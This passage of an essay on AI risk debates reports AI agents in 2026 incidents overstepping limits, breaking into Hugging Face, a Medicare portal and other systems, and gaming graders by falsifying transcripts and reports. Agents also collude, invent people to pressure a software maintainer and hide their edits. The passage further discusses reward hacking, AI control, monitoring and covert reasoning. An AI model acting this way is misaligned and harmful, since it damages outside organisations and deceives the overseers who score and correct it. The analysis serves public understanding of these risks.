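*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the asteroid example because an asteroid follows one physical path, whereas the danger from AI depends on billions of choices about how to use it, on hostile users, and on how complicated systems behave. The essay concludes that AI is closer to nuclear war. AI probably has features of both. Researchers could discover whether a certain training method produces power-seeking agents, but whether some company will use the method anyway depends on people's decisions.

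Alexander and his colleagues think the category is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Someone with perfect knowledge of the future would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0 or 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will erode social trust, although they have no precise model of that risk either.

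The group also complains that people can treat uncertainty as if it were safety. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because no one had proved that the new coronavirus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. The warning is fair, but it only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because there are no similar past events to count and no exact model to calculate from, but they don't conclude that the probability is zero. They support preparing for catastrophes in ways that would help whether or not superintelligence arrives.

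### Resilience and nonproliferation

Those preparations are meant to build resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour early warning systems, reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences against hackers and bioterrorists, who are dangerous with or without AI. They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean using licences, export controls or bans on releasing models openly to limit who can have powerful AI.

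Their practical objection is that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcing nonproliferation would require increasingly intrusive measures. They also think nonproliferation is fragile. If most of the world depended on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A policy that relied on keeping models secret would fail as soon as someone leaked one.

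They acknowledge that encouraging competition and open models would make societies more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously, with readiness to change course.

Alexander and his colleagues support much of the programme, including incident reports and whistleblower protection, and describe Narayanan and Kapoor as about three-quarters allies. They disagree that spreading AI widely makes a government better able to respond to a crisis. They point out that a terrorist group's money is easier to cut off when there are a few large banks than when there are thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also argue that AIs used for defence would not help much if those AIs were misaligned too.

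The choice depends partly on how bad the worst failures could be. Resilience suited nuclear power because its accidents were survivable. It would help with nearly any AI failure that left people in charge, but would be useless if they lost control. In July 2026, introducing his talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. In its 2025 reply, Alexander's group expected such AI within 2 to 10 years, and expected AI companies to use the resulting systems internally first, where outside institutions have little chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views in September 2026, but *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still describes alignment as only one defence among many and resilience as the most neglected.

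### A forecast about persuasion

People can keep control of AI more easily if it can't persuade them to give up that control. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting world events. They argued that people are already close to the best possible performance at both tasks, and that what remains is mostly chance.

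*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on the prediction about persuasion. In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Three experiments measured changes of opinion on British political questions. AI models moved opinions about 6 points further on a 100-point scale than world championship debaters, and still led by about 4 points after debaters had practised with a coaching tool.

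For the fourth experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After a conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

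This result bears on the forecast because AI beat trained professionals at getting people to give up money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study, in which AI tried to persuade people to give away a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Someone who gives up a pound to help children may be doing what they want. Hackenburg and colleagues call the decision low-stakes, and when they offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect on donations. A direct test would require persuading people to do something they would regret, such as handing over a password or signing a bad loan, which would be difficult to do ethically.

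The result is stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the forecast. If human persuaders were already near the limit, AI should not have beaten champions and professionals so consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor had also named speed as an important human limitation but thought it irrelevant to most tasks. In this study, speed seems to have accounted for most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote fewer than 60, and it made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

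An operator deciding whether to give an AI more access may be harder to persuade than a paid volunteer deciding what to do with a pound. Still, it would be unwise to rely on human judgement as a safeguard on the assumption that AI can't be unusually persuasive.

### Goals and nuclear-grade standards

Other sceptics object to describing machines as having goals at all. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, treats AGI as an illusion that distracts governments, and argues that people wrongly attribute goals and motives to machines. Sinha (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern and derails policy.

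This is a useful warning against assuming that an AI must fear death or crave power because people do. But the argument about the coffee-fetching robot doesn't depend on such feelings. The practical question is whether an AI system reliably chooses actions that lead to some result, even when people try to prevent it.

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an article for *Time*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI companies should meet nuclear-grade safety standards now in high-risk uses, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. She considers AGI hypothetical and sees no scientific basis for predicting when it will emerge, if ever. But safety engineers assume that small failures can combine into large ones, so nuclear regulators examine everything in a plant, from the software to the concrete. Her example is the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United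 States, in which a tiny software bug played a part.

Khlaaf accuses AI companies of using the nuclear comparison selectively. They warned that future systems could be as dangerous as nuclear war, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the European Union's AI law would over-regulate OpenAI's existing systems. She also opposes a general licensing scheme for AI, which she thinks would give a privileged few control over basic software. She wants regulators to apply existing safety methods to the hardware, software and data in dangerous applications. She argues that if companies can't trace and prevent the harms their systems cause today, they are not ready to control larger ones.

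Khlaaf's argument also implies that nuclear power's safety record should not be taken for granted. She and her colleague Sofia Guerra both support nuclear energy, and Guerra said in the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that "it's safe because we make it safe". They worry that AI now threatens the work that keeps it safe. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes how AI companies' demand for electricity has pressured regulators to reconsider established rules, including the principle that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable.

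Applying nuclear standards to AI would be harder than Khlaaf suggests. Safety engineers can test a valve, estimate how often it will fail and work out what would happen if it did. They can test the computers that run a language model in much the same way, but nobody can yet break the model itself into parts with known failure rates. A regulator who applied the standards strictly might have to keep language models out of the most dangerous uses until that became possible.

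## Do AI agents act against their makers, and can we learn from the failures?

Until 2026, most of the evidence on whether AI agents would act against the people running them came from thought experiments, toy systems and staged tests. That year, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers and tried to deceive strangers without being asked to. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for cases where an AI system does something its operators have not permitted and they do not promptly stop it.

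### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts but could redact what they published.

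OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and those agents looked for another way to pass. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. So they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on their message board quickly joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

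The known damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached only a limited set of customers' assets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. By then the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar surprise in its own research environment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer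 into approving the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. That rate probably overstates how often an agent would start such behaviour on its own, because the runs were not independent. One agent publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

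An earlier breach took longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in parliament, that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said officials did not believe it had reached personal information.

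By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they should be doing this, then went ahead. The second decided the money was "effectively abandoned".

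### Misaligned agents or careless companies

Many AI safety researchers see these incidents as failures of alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about OpenAI's models, says a model that gets around its instructions to finish a task is showing "the most classic alignment failure of all". He considers this an early form of instrumental convergence, in which agents with different goals find the same means useful. Access to other people's computers, for example, helped the agents with tasks as different as passing a hacking test and researching medical spending.

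Bengio thinks training may have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat. If an automated scorer misses a cheat, it rewards the agent, which makes similar cheating more likely. The hospital case fits his explanation. Forlini reports that the AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. This is the same kind of failure as in the tomato experiment. Thorstad's objection that such failures belong to very simple systems is harder to defend after 2026. OpenAI has also acknowledged a problem with alignment and, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

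Security specialists have mostly blamed the people running the tests. Country News took AISI's report as evidence of lax safeguards around agents that companies are already selling. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, concludes that the agents were not inherently malicious and that oversight had not kept up with their autonomy. AISI's account partly supports this. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters, and never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it within the rules, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

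According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe, because a government institute found the British incident in its own tests and OpenAI took months to disclose most of its cases.

The explanations from alignment and security are compatible. The agents had the opportunity because security was poor, and they took it because they were poorly aligned. Nuclear plants need security against people, but not against the reactor itself. A company that needs security against its own product faces the kind of hazard that AISafety.info describes, even if the product is still fairly easy to contain.

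In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two groups. They see the incidents as mainly a security problem and think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think old security practices are enough for new agents, so they want more investment in AI control, meaning measures that limit what an agent can do whether or not it has the intended goals. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they govern themselves.

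Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They prefer to identify specific dangers and build defences against each. They put cyberattacks first because agents can carry them out without human help, but say biological and military risks also need attention.

Their position fits the agents of 2026 well. A maintainer stopped the worst of the British attempts just by reading the code carefully. Control is a less complete answer for much more capable agents, because people can prepare specific defences only against dangers they have thought of. When one AI supervises another, control also depends partly on the supervisor's alignment. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

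### Whether the agents went rogue

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In the Noema essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford, argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. In their view, such an AI would need an intelligence general enough to overpower humanity but too limited to notice that a literal reading of its orders has become absurd.

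When a plan keeps failing, people can step back and ask whether it makes sense. Archer and Suhendra argue that people who do this make the plan their own and become responsible for it. A language model can't do this because it is a "plot extender", which continues the story that its instructions began and can't find the story itself absurd. The attack on Hugging Face therefore shows the limits of the agents' intelligence, though Archer and Suhendra accept that agents with such limits are still a risk.

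Several of the agents asked in writing whether they were acting ethically, which seems at first to refute this. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these doubts were part of the story too, because they changed nothing. But people who fear AGI have been describing just this kind of agent, one that pursues its task despite every reason to stop, like the robot that fetches coffee without questioning the task. For the kind of harm seen in 2026, the distinction doesn't reduce the danger, since the attackers' inability to take responsibility for their plan didn't make Hugging Face any safer.

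The danger of a larger catastrophe would be lower if AI agents couldn't have lasting aims of their own. An agent that only continued its present task would have no reason to behave well for years while waiting for an opportunity, so its record on small tasks would be good evidence of how it would behave on large ones. The main incidents are consistent with this, since the agents were trying to finish what someone had told them to do. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell from the agents' reasoning, even their attempts to falsify their own transcripts were meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

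The agents at OpenAI changed their methods when one failed, divided the work among themselves, and recruited others to run experiments. They may not have questioned their goal, but they were flexible about how to reach it, and that flexibility makes an opponent hard to contain. Their behavior gives us less reason to hope that an agent that couldn't reconsider its plans would be too rigid to outwit people for long.

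The incidents therefore show that agents act against their operators' wishes, usually to complete the tasks their operators gave them. This is good evidence that agents will act on goals and that training will not reliably give them the intended ones, which are the first two of the four claims in the case for a special danger. It is much weaker evidence that agents would resist correction or seek power on a large scale.

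### Whether the warnings come in time

Misaligned agents would be less alarming if people could learn from their failures, as engineers learned from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis holds that dangerous AI behaviour appears in mild forms well before it can do serious harm. In their September essay, they say that the incidents support it. The agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from able to do serious harm, yet the public reacted fiercely. A report on the Hugging Face attack, quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, found that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

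People also responded to the failures. OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring for misalignment. In September, it published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed the grader's misconduct of 6 October within ten days, much faster than before. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and the Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

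Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless admit several mistakes in their original essay. They paid too little attention to what could go wrong while a company develops and tests a model, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in a particular field such as hacking. They maintain that many of their distinctive claims have held up.

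The first of these mistakes matters most for comparing AI with other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor had counted on people stepping in when someone puts AI to use. But in 2026, agents that their developers had not yet released reached outsiders' computers, though nobody outside the companies had decided to trust those agents with anything.

An incident on a German wiki shows that a mild early failure doesn't always prevent a worse one. OpenAI's agents had taken over the site to exchange messages, and on 26 May they began posing as an administrator. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that these events closely paralleled the ones that led to the attack on Hugging Face about six weeks later. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. The incident was an early warning that did little harm, as the continuity hypothesis predicts, but OpenAI either missed it or knew about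 it and did too little.

Outsiders can't learn from a failure they don't know about. Australian Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to report the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tips 83 days after the breach, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. His office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The convention that followed Chernobyl requires governments to report nuclear accidents promptly, but Australia had to wait for a private company to review its own records.

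Delays are more costly when the technology is changing quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result: Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. At twice the pace, a delay of 83 days allows as much progress as 166 days did before:

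83 × 2 = 166

The estimate is uncertain. METR's figures ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so the equivalent delay could be from 91 to 241 days. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The result may not apply to messier work, and outsiders can't check it fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a safety lesson can be out of date before developers learn it if the next model has abilities that the last one lacked. Engineers redesigning the control rods in the Soviet Union's remaining RBMK reactors did not face this problem, because the reactors did not become more capable in the meantime.

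Developers set warning thresholds to notice such changes before they become dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, so the warning may have been late.

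Investigators also need to understand what an agent did and why. Much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack comes from the agents' written reasoning, which the agents apparently didn't try to falsify even while they tampered with the record of their actions. Future investigators may not be able to rely on such reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan note that many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly.

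The continuity hypothesis is also difficult to test, because the record contains only the failures that someone discovered and would miss agents that hid their traces well. Training models against every failure that developers catch could make this problem worse. Suppose a model has 100 ways of cheating, half of them crude and half subtle, and a grader can recognise 45 of the crude ones and 5 of the subtle ones. If training removes those 50, the grader will find no more cheating, but 50 ways will remain, 45 of them subtle. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some of their checks out of training, so that a model isn't rewarded for getting past them.
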